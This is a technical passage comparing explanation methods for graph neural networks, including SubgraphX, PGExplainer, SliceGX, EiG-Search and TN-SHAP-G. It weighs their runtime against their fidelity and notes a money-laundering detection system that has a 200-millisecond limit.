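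When an explainer needs training, its average time per graph depends on how many graphs it explains. In the SubgraphX paper, PGExplainer took 362 seconds to train and then 0.02 seconds per molecule. Its total time, including training, falls below SubgraphX's at the fifth molecule and GNNExplainer's at the 23rd. *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports the time for 100 explanations, which is a useful unit as long as training time is reported with it.

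### Faster subgraph methods

Verma and colleagues found that their tree search was faster than SubgraphX for small explanations. Their search adds nodes instead of pruning them, so it reaches a small subgraph in a few steps. On BA-2Motifs, however, it had higher fidelity than SubgraphX only for larger explanations, so a user who wants small explanations of such graphs may have to accept lower fidelity to gain speed.

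*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the output of each layer of a GNN. Its algorithm for single nodes guarantees at least half of the best possible score, which is much stronger than any guarantee SubgraphX offers. But the score combines how many nodes the selected ones influence with how varied the nodes' internal vectors are, and neither measures faithfulness. The algorithm does check that the subgraph preserves the prediction when kept or changes it when removed, so the explanation is valid in that sense, but the guarantee doesn't extend to Fidelity. SliceGX also needs access to the model's layers, while SubgraphX needs only inputs and outputs.

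*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) speeds up GNN-LRP, which traces a prediction back through the network along every possible walk. For a subgraph of 10 nodes and a three-layer model, there can be 1,000 walks, and the number grows exponentially with the number of layers. The new method, sGNN-LRP, adds up the contributions at each node as it goes instead of listing the walks. It was much faster than GNNExplainer and about as fast as simple gradient methods. But it needs the model's weights and a rule for passing relevance back through each type of layer. It also scores only a given subgraph, so finding the best one still requires a search.

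*EiG-Search* (2024) shortens the search itself by scoring and ranking every edge, then evaluating only the subgraphs made of the top edge, the top two, the top three and so on. This leaves 31 candidates in total for an average Mutagenicity molecule, which has 44 million possible sets of 10 bonds alone. The method can miss a small subgraph of two bonds that matter only together, because each bond may rank low individually.

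*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) trains a simpler surrogate model of how the GNN responds to coalitions of nodes. The surrogate's structure follows the graph, and training it takes relatively few runs of the GNN. The method then computes Shapley values from the surrogate with a formula, without sampling. These values are exact for the surrogate, but they will be wrong for the GNN if the surrogate misrepresents how two groups of atoms interact in it. A test of faithfulness therefore has to delete parts of the graph and run the original GNN on what remains.

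Some applications leave no time for a search. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering that must retrieve data, score a payment and explain the result within 200 milliseconds. According to the paper, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX exceed that limit by orders of magnitude. The timings above support this for SubgraphX and GNNExplainer, but a trained PGExplainer took only 20 milliseconds per molecule. The system takes a similar approach to PGExplainer. It runs a slow search in advance and uses a trained function to predict the search's result in one pass. Because the function can be wrong where the search would have been right, *KONTOGRAPH* reports the measured loss in fidelity, including one case where the measure turned out to be meaningless.
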